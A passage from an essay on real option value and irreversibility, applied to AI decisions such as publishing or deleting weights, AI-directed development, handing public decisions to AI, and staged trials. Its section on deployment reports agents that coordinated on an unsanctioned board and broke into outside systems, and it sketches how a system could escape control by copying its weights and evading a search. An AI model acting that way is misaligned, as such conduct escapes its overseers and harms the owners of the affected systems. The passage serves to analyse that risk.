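Bernanke also points out that uncertainty that is unlikely to shrink soon doesn't affect the timing of an investment. Conversely, *News About News* shows that firms invest less now when they hear that information may arrive sooner. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* found that American manufacturers invested less when uncertainty was greater, which is some evidence that real firms behave as the theory predicts, although it doesn't show that they set their hurdles correctly.

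### Two different option values

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that real option value and quasi-option value are equivalent. Mensink and Requate (2005) showed that they are equal only in special cases, and Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, worked out the general relation between them.

The difference lies in what each one compares. Quasi-option value compares holding back and learning with holding back and not learning. Real option value compares the best plan when the company can wait and learn with the best plan when it must choose now or never. In the release example, with a first-period benefit of 20, the relevant amounts are:

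| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much better is publishing now than never publishing? | 28 |
| If the company holds back and learns nothing, what is the chance to publish later worth? | 8 |
| If it holds back, how much does learning add? | 40 (quasi-option value) |
| How much does the company gain from being able to postpone, compared with choosing now or never? | 20 (real option value) |

Traeger calls the second amount the simple option value. When publishing now is better than never publishing, and waiting is better still, the amounts fit together as

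40 + 8 − 28 = 20.

The company can therefore use either concept to decide. It should wait if the real option value is positive or, equivalently, if the quasi-option value and the simple option value together exceed the gain from publishing now. Leaving out the simple option value can lead to the wrong choice. If the first-period benefit were 35, for instance, publishing now would be worth 43, which is more than the quasi-option value of 40 but less than the 48 from waiting.

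Either option value can be the larger one. With a first-period benefit of 60, the quasi-option value is still 40, but the real option value is zero because the company would publish now even if it could postpone. If publishing now instead brought a first-period loss of 5, it would be worth only 3, and the real option value would be 48 − 3 = 45, more than the quasi-option value.

*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) applies both concepts to a widget factory with twice the cost and twice the prices of Pindyck's, and finds a real option value of 173 and a quasi-option value of 227. The paper concludes that quasi-option value has limited practical use. Traeger agrees that real option value gives the simpler decision rule, but thinks that quasi-option value, together with the simple option value, better shows what a decision-maker is trading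 off. For example, a company debating whether to wait for a safety test may want to know how much of the case for waiting depends on the test.

### When is a chance to act later really an option?

All these calculations assume that someone will make the later choice well. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that managers often call a project an option when a good later choice is unlikely. The holder of a share option can't affect the share's value, can look up its price at any time, and knows when the option expires. A firm developing a new technology changes its value by working on it, has no market price to consult, and often has no deadline. Adner and Levinthal call the first situation "wait and see" and the second "act and see".

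The difference matters most when a project goes badly. A failed test doesn't prove that success is impossible, because the technology might work with another year of development or sell in another market. Executives who oversee many projects can drop one fairly easily, but the managers who run it may have their careers tied to it. One firm that Adner and Levinthal talked to used the name "death row" for projects that it had agreed to end but kept reprieving. If a firm values a project on the assumption that it will stop after bad results, and then doesn't stop, it has overvalued the project.

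Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to set in advance the project's scope, its deadlines and the conditions for ending it. But the firm may then abandon a project that has failed at its original purpose but produced something else of value. They think the option approach suits an overseas factory or a licence better than open-ended research.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) condenses their conditions into three: a credible right to act later, a limited loss if things go badly, and a meaningful decision still to make. A company that keeps a model's weights private can meet all three. It can still publish them next year, and as long as nobody steals them, waiting mainly costs it the benefits of publishing sooner. The third condition is the most likely to fail. If outside testers report a danger, the staff who have spent a year preparing the release can propose more safety training and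 another test, and no result will prove that the model can never be made safe enough. The company has a better claim to hold an option if it says beforehand which results would stop publication and gives the decision to someone whose career doesn't depend on the release.

Other AI decisions fit the economists' sense of an option less well. Suppose a government lets companies put AI systems into schools and hospitals, and says it is keeping the option to restrict them. It has a credible right to restrict them only if the law gives it that authority. The possible loss is not limited in advance, because harm can spread with use. By the time the evidence arrives, schools and hospitals may depend on the systems too heavily for a ban to be realistic. The government may therefore learn a great deal without holding an option in the economists' sense.

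### Models of AI adoption and release

Tewari's paper is about whether a firm should install an AI system now, run a limited pilot or wait. The firm expects AI to improve but doesn't know by how much. If it installs a system now, it spends money it can't recover, earns income at once, and captures only part of the later improvement, because the system depends on today's models and software. If it waits, it sees how good the technology becomes before deciding. A pilot costs less than full installation and earns no operating income, but the firm learns how to use AI and can still decide against full installation later.

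More uncertainty about future AI raises the value of waiting and of running a pilot, since the firm can decline full installation if progress disappoints. It doesn't change the value of installing now, which depends only on average progress. Faster expected progress can also make it better to delay full installation. In one of Tewari's illustrations, today's AI has a level of 1 and a system installed now captures a fifth of any later improvement. The table compares the three choices at two expected future levels.

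| Expected future level | Install now | Run a pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

All three choices become more valuable when the firm expects better AI, but the pilot gains the most. The ranking depends heavily on how easily the firm can upgrade. Installing now becomes the best choice once the system captures about 48 percent of later improvement if the expected level is 1.8, or about 73 percent if it is 2.4.

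These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI. The basic model leaves out competitors and assumes that a firm knows in advance how much a pilot will teach it. A pilot is worth paying for only if its lessons will still be useful when the firm decides whether to install the full system. Tewari therefore advises firms to decide beforehand which results would lead them to install the system and which to abandon it, much as Adner and Levinthal would. Tewari also cites a 2026 study by Gandhi and colleagues, which found that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI cut their investment after the public launch of a popular AI assistant in late 2022. Gandhi and colleagues interpreted the cut as a decision to wait while the effects were uncertain.

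Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, models a company that develops AI. The company can make a cheap, reversible "patch", such as a small adjustment to an existing model, or an expensive "pivot" to a new base model, which is harder to reverse. It also controls how often it publishes information about performance and safety. In Buhai's analysis, the company does best to wait until its situation reaches one of two thresholds, one for a patch and one for a pivot. It briefly stops publishing before a major release, and the public can see this. Buhai offers this as an explanation for the long quiet periods, bursts of small updates and occasional big releases at AI companies, and proposes ways to test it against release notes and safety reports.

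Arrow, Fisher and Henry took the arrival of information as given, but here the company partly controls it. If Buhai's prediction is right, outsiders will get the least new information just before the step that is hardest to reverse. A regulator or customer relying on the company's reports to decide whether to object would then have little information, even if the company's own timing was ideal.

### Whose option is it?

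Both papers calculate what is best for a firm, but the mathematics works equally well for society if the analyst counts everyone's gains and losses. McDonald and Siegel did this for a proposed canal through Everglades National Park, counting both construction and lost recreation as costs. A private canal company that paid only for construction would use the same formula with a lower cost, and might build much sooner.

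The release example shows how far the two can differ. Its figures are for society as a whole. Suppose that the company receives all the benefits of publication but would bear only 50 of the 200 that criminals' use would cost. For the company, publishing now is worth

20 + 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 50 = 58,

while waiting is worth 48, so it publishes. Society would have been better off by 20 if it had waited. By Bernanke's rule, the company needs a first-period benefit of only 0.2 × 50 = 10 to justify publishing now, but society needs 40.

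A company can also be too cautious from society's point of view. It can't easily charge for weights that anyone may copy, so most of the benefit may go to other people. If publishing now would bring society 60 in the first period and the company received only 5 of it, the company would wait, because 5 is less than its threshold of 10, even though society would want it to publish at once. To tell which way a particular company is likely to err, we would need to know its share of the early benefits and its share of the possible harm, and we can't learn either from a high real option value in the company's own accounts.

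## Which AI choices cannot be undone?

The models in the last two sections assume that a choice is either permanent or reversible at a known cost. Developers and governments don't start out knowing this about their choices on AI, so they have to work out which ones fit either description.

Every choice is irreversible in the sense that time runs in one direction, so all losses are permanent, as Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon can never spend the same afternoon working. A government that delays an Alaskan oil project for five years can't go back and sell the oil in those years. This trivial sense doesn't help a company decide whether to publish a model's weights, since publishing and holding back both use up time.

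Irreversibility needs a further condition to be a useful idea, because some permanent changes, such as losing a wisdom tooth, don't call for a special principle. For environmental harm, Sunstein requires that the lasting change also be large and for the worse. For option value, the choice must also rule out a later option that someone might want after learning more.

Sunstein thinks that people who worry about irreversible harm have two different things in mind. One, from economics, is the loss of flexibility, which matters only if someone will learn something later. The other, from environmental ethics, is the loss of something irreplaceable. People who mourn an extinct species of tiger don't think that money or another animal could take its place. They may still accept trade-offs, because a thing can be irreplaceable without being infinitely valuable. This second concern applies even if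 nobody will learn anything, but it doesn't tell anyone how much to pay or how long to wait.

### Obstacles and degrees

Undoing a choice may be physically impossible, as with an extinct species, or possible but too expensive, as with some cleared forests. Sometimes people can stop an action but not repair the harm it has done. A government can close a polluting factory, but it can't bring back the people the pollution killed. And sometimes the people who could reverse a choice won't. In a 1989 case about a development in an unspoiled area, Judge Stephen Breyer described an "instinct not to tear down projects once they are built". He thought courts should consider this instinct when an agency wants to start work before studying the environmental effects.

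*The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 91 articles that made substantial use of "irreversible" or "reversible" and found that about three quarters gave no definition. Some researchers used "irreversible" to mean that a change could never be reversed. Others meant that it could not be reversed on a timescale that matters to people, even if it might reverse naturally in ten thousand years. Manson (2007) separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and asks whether each one only describes a change or also implies a value judgment about it.

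*Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore a system's performance. Its degree depends on how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke the action, and whether something else can replace what was lost. Whether a replacement is acceptable depends on what people value. For example, a new bridge can replace a medieval one for people who only want it to carry traffic, but not for people who value the original stonework.

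Complete reversal is a poor test of whether a choice can be undone, because the last part is often the hardest to reverse. Eckerström Liedholm, in *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions*, gives the example of flour spilled on a floor. Most of it is easy to sweep up, but finding every particle is almost impossible. This rising difficulty also matters in economics. The irreversibility effect can fail when every acre of land costs the same to restore, but Mäler finds that it holds again if the first acre costs almost nothing to restore and each further acre costs more.

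Even a small cost of reversal can change a decision considerably. Davis and Cairns (2015), in *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"*, study a firm that can open and close a project as often as it likes and recovers a fixed share of its cost at each closure. If the firm recovers everything, uncertainty doesn't affect when it invests. If it recovers slightly less, it should wait for a better project, much as it would if the investment were permanent. The table applies their model to the standard case from the last section, with interest and payout rates of 4 percent and a volatility of 20 percent. The project's value here is what its expected income would be worth if the firm never closed it.

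| Share of the cost recovered on closing | Value at which the firm should invest |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 × cost |
| 99% | 1.22 × cost |
| 90% | 1.52 × cost |
| 50% | 1.89 × cost |
| 0% | 2.00 × cost |

A firm that would lose only a tenth of its money on closing should therefore demand about half the extra return it would demand from a permanent investment. So option value may still be significant even when an AI decision is mostly reversible. Mäler's result on uncertain irreversibility also gives some reason for caution whenever a decision might be permanent, so a critic doesn't need to prove that it is.

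### Publishing weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can undo the release only if everyone who has a copy deletes it. Copying the weights is cheap because a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

In April 2024 a team at Microsoft published a model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within about a day because the team had missed a required test for toxic output. The technology site 404 Media reported that other people had already downloaded the weights and posted copies. In August of that year the company Runway took down its official copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, and users turned to copies elsewhere. Neither publisher could withdraw the copies that other people held.

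A developer can still make copies of a model's weights harder to find by asking websites to remove them, and cloud companies can refuse to run the model. These measures may stop casual users, but a single remaining copy is enough to replace all the others. The developer also can't repair a fault in copies that other people hold, whereas it can change a model on its own servers for every user at once.

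The harm from a published model may be easier to limit than the spread of its copies. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes an urgent effort in October 2026 to deal with serious security flaws that advanced AI systems had found in the internet's core software. If engineers fix the flaws that a published model can exploit, they remove some of the danger even though the weights stay public. An old model also matters less once much better ones are widely available. But these remedies work less well for some harms, such as a new disease, because nobody can patch the human body the way engineers patch software.

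Publishing is therefore irreversible in practice, though its effects may be reversible. In the release example, the loss of 200 in the bad case should count only the harm that remains after society has done what it can to protect itself. If better defences would cut that loss to 100, the first-period benefit needed to justify publishing now would fall from 40 to 20.

### Theft of weights

Although no company chooses to have its model weights stolen, each chooses how much to spend on security and can revise that choice until a theft happens. To undo a theft, the company would have to find the thief, recover every copy and make sure that none remained.

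Recovering stolen weights is sometimes more feasible than recalling published ones, because a thief may keep the only stolen copy secret. If the police seize the thief's computer within hours, they may recover everything, but the company would struggle to confirm that they had. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, notes that outsiders may never know whether an attempt to repair a loss is enough. If the thief works for a foreign government, the courts and police in the company's own country may have no way to search for copies.

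A limited release can also become a public one. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its first LLaMA model. About a week later someone posted the weights where anyone could download them. Meta asked for their removal, but they kept spreading. A company that gives weights to a few trusted partners therefore relies on every partner to keep them secure.

### Deleting weights

Deleting a model's weights is in some ways easier to make permanent than publishing them. If a developer destroys every copy, no one can recover the exact model. A developer that kept the data and code could train another one, which might take months and cost as much as the original, but random differences in training would still produce somewhat different weights.

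Whether the new model would be a substitute depends on whether someone needs the old model's function or its identity, a distinction Verbruggen makes. A customer who used the old model to translate documents might not notice the change, but a researcher who wants to know why it gave someone dangerous advice needs that exact model, because a similar one may not behave the same way. People who think an AI system might have moral importance may also object that a replacement is a different individual.

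A developer that deletes a model, even a dangerous one, gives up the option to study or use it later. Keeping the model leaves more options open if the developer can store it securely. Otherwise, deletion may be the only way to prevent a theft, which would be just as permanent. Deletion gives no protection if someone else already has a copy.

### Deploying a system that may escape control

If an AI system runs on a company's own servers, the company can usually withdraw it within hours. Customers may complain, and harm already done will remain, but the company can stop further use. This changes if the system can act outside the company's computers in ways the company doesn't notice or can't stop.

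In July 2026, during a test by OpenAI, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had also accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the company did not notice at first.

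These incidents are good evidence that isolation can fail and that a company may be slow to find out, but weaker evidence that a deployment can become permanent. An agent that breaks into another computer may still depend on a model running on its developer's servers, in which case the developer can end the attack by switching the model off. To escape for good, a system would need to copy its weights elsewhere, obtain enough computing power to run them, and avoid being found. Someone would then have to find and shut down every copy, as with stolen weights, but the system might also be trying to thwart the search.

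Deployment is therefore easy to reverse while the developer stays in control of the system, but may be impossible to reverse if the developer loses control. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely that is, and the likelihood depends on the system's abilities as well as on how the developer deploys it. Many earlier models stayed under their developers' control, but that is only limited reassurance about a much more capable one.

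### Letting AI direct its own development

Anthropic said that its AI model Claude was already writing more than 90 percent of the company's code in September 2026 and was speeding up the development of the next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026). If people still choose the goals, review the results and decide whether to train the next model, they have delegated work to Claude without giving up control over what gets built.

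Suppose a company went further and let AI systems choose the research and approve their own successors. To reverse this, the company would have to go back to a model it trusted and return the decisions to its staff. After a week, it could do so fairly easily if it had kept the old weights. After several generations of models, its staff might face a large body of code and research that they had never followed, and might struggle to tell which model was the last one they could trust. The company would also lose the progress made since that model, and could fall behind competitors that carried on.

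Speed may matter even more than cost. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for keeping meaningful human supervision because if AI builds new generations of models too autonomously, their abilities could grow faster than people can control or adapt to them (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* raises the question of whether the whole field should slow down as it nears systems that can improve themselves repeatedly.

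Both companies know the technology well and could profit from the step they are warning about. But their warnings are predictions, and no company has yet tried to take back control after several generations of AI-directed research. A company could reduce the uncertainty by practising, for example by asking its staff to reconstruct and explain a month of work by AI systems and measuring how long they take. If they need more than a month, the AI systems are producing work faster than the staff can check it.

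### Transferring public decisions to AI

In November 2026 the heads of leading AI companies argued publicly about how much authority people should give to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited Amodei's past remarks that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Supporters of this view argue that once self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

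Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will, and that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Castro reports that he also accused the article of confusing letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios, which published the article, stood by it. Castro suggests that the leaders may be closer in practice than their language implies. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build.

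Most of this dispute is about whether people *should* give up control, but Amodei's distinction also helps with the separate question of whether they could take it back. A city that lets AI drive its buses could train human drivers again, perhaps within a year. Suppose a government lets an AI system decide who receives disability benefits. The legislature could restore the officials' authority with a single vote, but it would also need officials who know how to judge the claims. If the agency had dismissed them ten years earlier, rebuilding the staff could take years, and claimants would suffer if the government switched the AI system off in the meantime.

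People could also lose the understanding needed to reverse decisions. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. A legislature in that position might keep full legal power to overrule AI systems but not know when to use it. The most extreme case would be an AI system that controlled the courts, elections or police that people would have to use to remove it.

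Such a transfer may happen without anyone ever voting for it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says people in the industry share a "silent consensus" that AI will take increasing control of companies and governments. He said in a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson (*OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026) that they agree because they think this is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball works for a competitor of Anthropic, and people's private expectations are difficult to verify. But control could plausibly shift this way, through small changes that add up, as Lindblom described. Each agency could hand over one more task for sensible reasons, while the staff who could take the tasks back gradually leave.

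In his reply, Amodei also made an argument that doesn't depend on whether the transfer is permanent. He compared the question to old debates about autocracy and said that faster decisions by a central authority would not justify giving up self-determination. This is close to Sunstein's idea of an irreplaceable good. On that view, better decisions don't make up for the loss of self-government, even if people could recover it later and would learn nothing by waiting.

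### Building data centres

The owner of a data centre can switch it off in a day, and can sell the chips, rent them out or use them for something other than AI. What can't be undone is mostly financial. Sunstein notes that even buying a computer is partly irreversible, because the buyer can't resell it for the full price. By the calculation above, a company that could recover half of what it spent should still invest almost as cautiously as one that could recover nothing.

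Other effects last longer. If fossil fuels supply the electricity, some of the resulting greenhouse gases will stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Closing the site also doesn't remove the models already trained there. If the worry is what those models can do, the important decision is whether to train or release them, although the site makes that possible.

Political obstacles to stopping a data centre grow as construction goes on. Castro cites a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57 percent of Americans opposed a data centre in their community. Before construction, opponents may only need to persuade officials to refuse a permit. Afterwards, they face an owner with money at stake, workers with jobs and perhaps a town that relies on the taxes, as well as the reluctance that Breyer described.

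### Passing an AI law

A legislature can repeal or amend its own laws, and sometimes does so quickly. Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024, and in August 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. A voluntary agreement is even easier to abandon because there is no law to repeal. Görgen describes a "morally binding" commitment that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026, under which no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties.

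Other laws last because people organise around them. Companies spend money to comply, officials build careers on enforcement, and groups that benefit defend the rules. Repealing a law also can't restore projects that people abandoned because of it. If the law allowed something irreversible, such as publishing dangerous model weights, repealing it would only prevent further cases.

Regulatory approvals can also be hard to reverse. Bocconi University, describing research on the timing of regulation, gives the example of Facebook's acquisitions, which regulators approved on incomplete knowledge and would find difficult to undo. But it also warns that letting regulators withdraw approval at any time can have a "chilling effect", because firms may not start useful projects for fear of a costly reversal.

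Sometimes a legislature wants a law to be hard to change. Sunstein compares this with Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens. A country might require a two-thirds vote to let AI command nuclear weapons, because it expects a future government to feel pressure to allow this in a crisis. The rule would deliberately give up some flexibility, and would be a mistake only if the country later had good reason to give AI that command but could not get the votes.

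The following table covers only how far people could undo each choice, and its times are rough estimates. An easily reversed choice may still matter more than one that is hard to reverse.

| Choice or event | Who would have to undo it | How fast | Main cost or obstacle | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Everyone with a copy | No realistic end date | One hidden copy can replace the rest | Irreversible in practice, though defences may limit the harm |
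| Theft of weights | Police, or the thief | Hours, if at all | Nobody can confirm that no copy remains | Usually irreversible |
| Deleting all copies of weights | The developer, by retraining | Months | Cost of training, and a somewhat different model | Irreversible for the exact model, partly reversible for its abilities |
| Deploying a system that may escape control | The developer; after an escape, also governments and owners of other computers | Hours before an escape, unknown afterwards | Finding every copy | High before an escape, possibly none afterwards |
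| Letting AI direct its own development | The developer | Days at first, longer with each generation | Lost progress and staff who can't follow the work | Falls with time, at an unknown rate |
| Transferring public decisions to AI | Legislatures and agencies | About a year for simple tasks, many years for whole institutions | Lost skills and dependence on the system | High for single tasks, low for government as a whole |
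| Building data centres | The owner, or a government | Days to close, months to sell equipment | Unrecovered spending and local interests | High for use of the site, partial for the money, none for past emissions |
| Passing an AI law | The legislature | Months to years | Votes, and interests that form around the law | High for the rule, variable for its effects |

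## Will waiting teach us what we need to know?

Quasi-option value is zero if no information will arrive, so the case for holding back a model's weights depends on how likely waiting is to reveal a danger.

In the release example so far, a company that waits usually finds out for certain whether its model is harmless. Real tests miss some dangers. Suppose instead that if the model is dangerous, the company discovers this during the first period with probability λ, and that its tests never condemn a harmless model. The company publishes in the second period unless it has found a danger. It then publishes a dangerous model by mistake with probability 0.2 × (1 − λ), so holding back is worth

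0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × (1 − λ) × 200 = 8 + 40λ.

The quasi-option value is now 40λ. Publishing at once is worth 28, so holding back is better only if λ is more than one half. A company that gives up less by waiting needs to learn less from it. If the first-period benefit were 5 instead of 20, any λ above one eighth would be enough.

Finding nothing is also evidence that the model is harmless, but its strength depends on λ, the probability that the tests would detect a harmful model. If the tests find nothing, the probability that the model is harmless rises from 80 percent to about 98 percent when λ is 0.9, but only to about 82 percent when λ is 0.1.

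Good tests also shorten the time worth waiting. If λ is 0.75, the first wait is worthwhile because it avoids an average loss of 0.2 × 0.75 × 200 = 30 and costs 20. If the tests find no danger, the chance of danger falls to about 6 percent. A second wait on the same terms would avoid an average loss of only about 9, which is less than the cost of 20, so the company should publish.

Some dangers may appear only when many people use a system. If that is true of the company's model, λ is zero for as long as the weights stay private. Holding back is then worth 8, and a company that goes by expected value should publish immediately, even though it can never undo the decision. Sam Altman of OpenAI took a similar position on AI in general when he told an interviewer in 2025 that the only way to deal with its risks properly is to "ship product and learn". *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro,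 Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes his remark as a sign of how uncertain those risks are.

### When time brings the information

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn by waiting. They model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, every sector using it suffers damage, and some can't switch back.

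If the danger exists, it comes to light at a constant rate, whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Each quiet year therefore makes society more confident. A sector should switch when

gain this year > μ × *h* × η × *L*,

where μ is the current probability that the danger exists, *h* is the yearly rate at which an existing danger appears, η is the chance that the sector will be unable to switch back, and *L* is the present value of what it would then lose. As time passes, μ falls and the gain grows, so more sectors switch. Those with the least potential damage go first, and under reasonable conditions adoption starts slowly and then speeds up.

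Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an example in which the initial chance of disaster is 20 percent, the danger takes 20 years on average to appear, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to switch back to the old one, which improves by 2 percent a year. The table shows the timing their formula implies for two growth rates of the new technology.

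| Share of sectors that have switched | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| The first sectors | 18 years | 9 years |
| Half | 35 years | 48 years |
| All | 43 years | 59 years |

The faster-growing technology spreads to the first sectors sooner but takes longer to reach all of them, because potential damage grows with the technology's abilities. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of it.

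These times depend heavily on the assumptions. In the model, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so early adopters would gain almost nothing. The rate of learning matters even more. If an existing danger took 2 years to appear on average instead of 20, then by the same formula the faster technology would be in every sector after about 13 years instead of 59. Someone who accepts the model could therefore favour decades of caution or a fairly quick rollout, depending on how fast they expect evidence to arrive.

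Acemoglu and Lensman say they assumed, mostly for simplicity, that learning about a technology does not depend on using it. They think the assumption is reasonable because people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before everyone has it. But they accept that early adoption might speed up learning, and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors.

### When use brings the information

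Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, makes the opposite assumption and often reaches the opposite conclusion. In his model, society chooses how much to use AI in each of two periods, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Full use brings a benefit of *b* per period. AI is harmful with probability μ, in which case full use also does damage of *d*, which is larger than *b*. Partial use brings benefit and damage in proportion. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out before the second period equals the level of use in the first, so society cannot find out if it doesn't use AI at all in the first period.

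Let *b* be 1, *d* be 5, and the discount factor, δ, be 0.9, so a gain of 1 in the second period counts as 0.9 today. Without learning, AI is worth using only if 1 − 5μ is positive, so the chance of harm, μ, has to be below 20 percent.

Suppose first that society can withdraw AI after the first period. If it uses AI fully and finds harm, it stops and gets nothing in the second period. Otherwise it carries on. The total value of starting is

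1 − 5μ + 0.9 × (1 − μ) = 1.9 − 5.9μ,

which is positive as long as μ is below about 32 percent. (The general threshold is (1 + δ)*b*/(*d* + δ*b*).) If the chance of harm is 25 percent, for example, society expects to lose 0.25 in the first period and gain 0.675 in the second. AI that looks harmful on average can thus be worth trying if people can learn from the trial and stop.

Now suppose that society can never reduce its use of AI. A larger trial is more likely to reveal harm, but also leaves society stuck with more of it. The best first-period level is

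*x* = [*b* − μ*d* + δμ(*d* − *b*)] / [2δμ(*d* − *b*)],

with a maximum of 1. If the chance of harm is 15 percent, this is 0.79/1.08, or about 0.73. Society would have used AI fully if it had expected to learn nothing, so the prospect of learning makes it more cautious. If the chance of harm is 22 percent, the best level is about 0.44, although without learning society would not have used AI at all. If this trial reveals no harm, the chance of harm falls to about 14 percent. That is below the 20 percent limit, so society then moves to full use. Full use from the start is best if the chance of harm is below about 12 percent, and no trial is worthwhile if it is above about 23 percent.

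The next table compares the best first-period levels. For learning by waiting, it assumes that laboratory studies would find half of all harms.

| Chance of harm | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible | Learning by waiting, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 15% | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 22% | 0 | 1 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 25% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
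| 35% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cautious choice at 15 percent improves the outcome only slightly. A level of 0.73 is worth about 0.51 over the two periods, compared with 0.475 for full use from the start.

Gans summarises how the prospect of learning changes first-period use of AI in four cases. He calls a planner optimistic if AI looks worth using even without learning, and pessimistic otherwise.

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
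|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | More use | Less if optimistic, more if pessimistic |
| Learning in the laboratory | No change | Less if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

The 1974 result belongs in the bottom right cell because it assumes that the choice is permanent and that information arrives whatever we choose. Anyone who applies it to AI has to defend both assumptions.

Which row applies depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory study works well when the laboratory resembles the outside world, as it often does for drugs and building materials, but less well when the effects depend on how people adapt. In a short trial, teachers might find that AI makes homework harder to assess and puts students off, but miss the personalised teaching that develops over several years, so the results would be too pessimistic. A new social media algorithm might seem harmless in a test and then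 change how people behave once everyone uses it, in which case the test results would be too optimistic.

One country can also learn from another's use of AI. French officials, for example, can wait and learn from what happens in American schools that use it. Gans notes that such spillovers usually lead to too little experimentation, because each country bears the full burden of its own trial but shares the lessons with everyone else.

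His model doesn't fit the publication of weights very well, since a company can't publish 44 percent of a model. It can only publish the weights or withhold them, and it can't undo publication, so society would learn about the harm from full use when it could no longer avoid it. What it learns may help with the next model, but adds nothing to the case for releasing this one.

### How much can a small trial teach?

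In Gans's model, a trial at 4 percent of full scale has only a 4 percent chance of revealing a harm. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that small trials are more informative than that. In their model, the chance of getting useful information from *n* users is (*n*/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users needed to make it certain and α is less than 1. If α is one half and κ is the whole population, a trial with 4 percent of the population has a 20 percent chance of producing useful information.

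If the technology looks beneficial on average and the release is reversible, the best policy is to release it to everyone and withdraw it if it goes badly. If it looks harmful on average, a limited trial is best. The size of the trial depends on the ratio of the expected later gain per person from the information to the expected loss per trial user. With the same α and κ, the best trial covers 4 percent of the population at a ratio of 0.4 and 25 percent at a ratio of 1.

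Developers left to themselves would run larger trials than society wants, because they bear little of the harm and tend to be more optimistic about it. The usual remedy in economics is a tax equal to the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues argue that this fails when a developer's beliefs are private. A developer who thinks harm is very unlikely will not expect to pay much tax. A tax based on the developer's own stated beliefs would have to be higher for optimists, so every developer would have a reason to claim to be worried. Guerreiro and colleagues propose that a regulator set the size of the trial, then approve a full release or order a withdrawal based on the results.

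Guerreiro and colleagues say that when they first presented their paper, people often thought it implausible that a company would restrict itself. They mention one that did. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a limited release of its Claude Mythos model meant to reveal risks before wider use.

In their model, trials serve no purpose if the first release can't be reversed, so the regulator should approve technologies that look beneficial on average and forbid the rest. They reach this conclusion because they represent irreversibility by giving the second period no weight. Gans's example keeps the second period. A partial trial can be worthwhile there even though nobody can undo it, because society can still decide whether to expand it. Irreversibility rules out trials only when even a small one commits everybody.

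### Speed limits

People probably learn about most technologies both from wider use and from the passage of time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both sources of information, which can interact. Suppose that AI tutors damage children's ability to concentrate, but only after five years of use. A trial in one school would be too small to detect the effect reliably, and putting the tutors in every school would not make it appear any sooner.

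In their model, an AI company decides how far to scale up in each period and can never scale back down. Compared with society, it gains more from success or suffers less from failure. It knows at least as much as the regulator, who doesn't know exactly what the company knows or wants. The regulator can respond with an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale that changes as public evidence comes in. For example, a school authority might cap AI tutors at 2 percent of schools this year and raise the cap to 10 percent next year unless the first results are bad.

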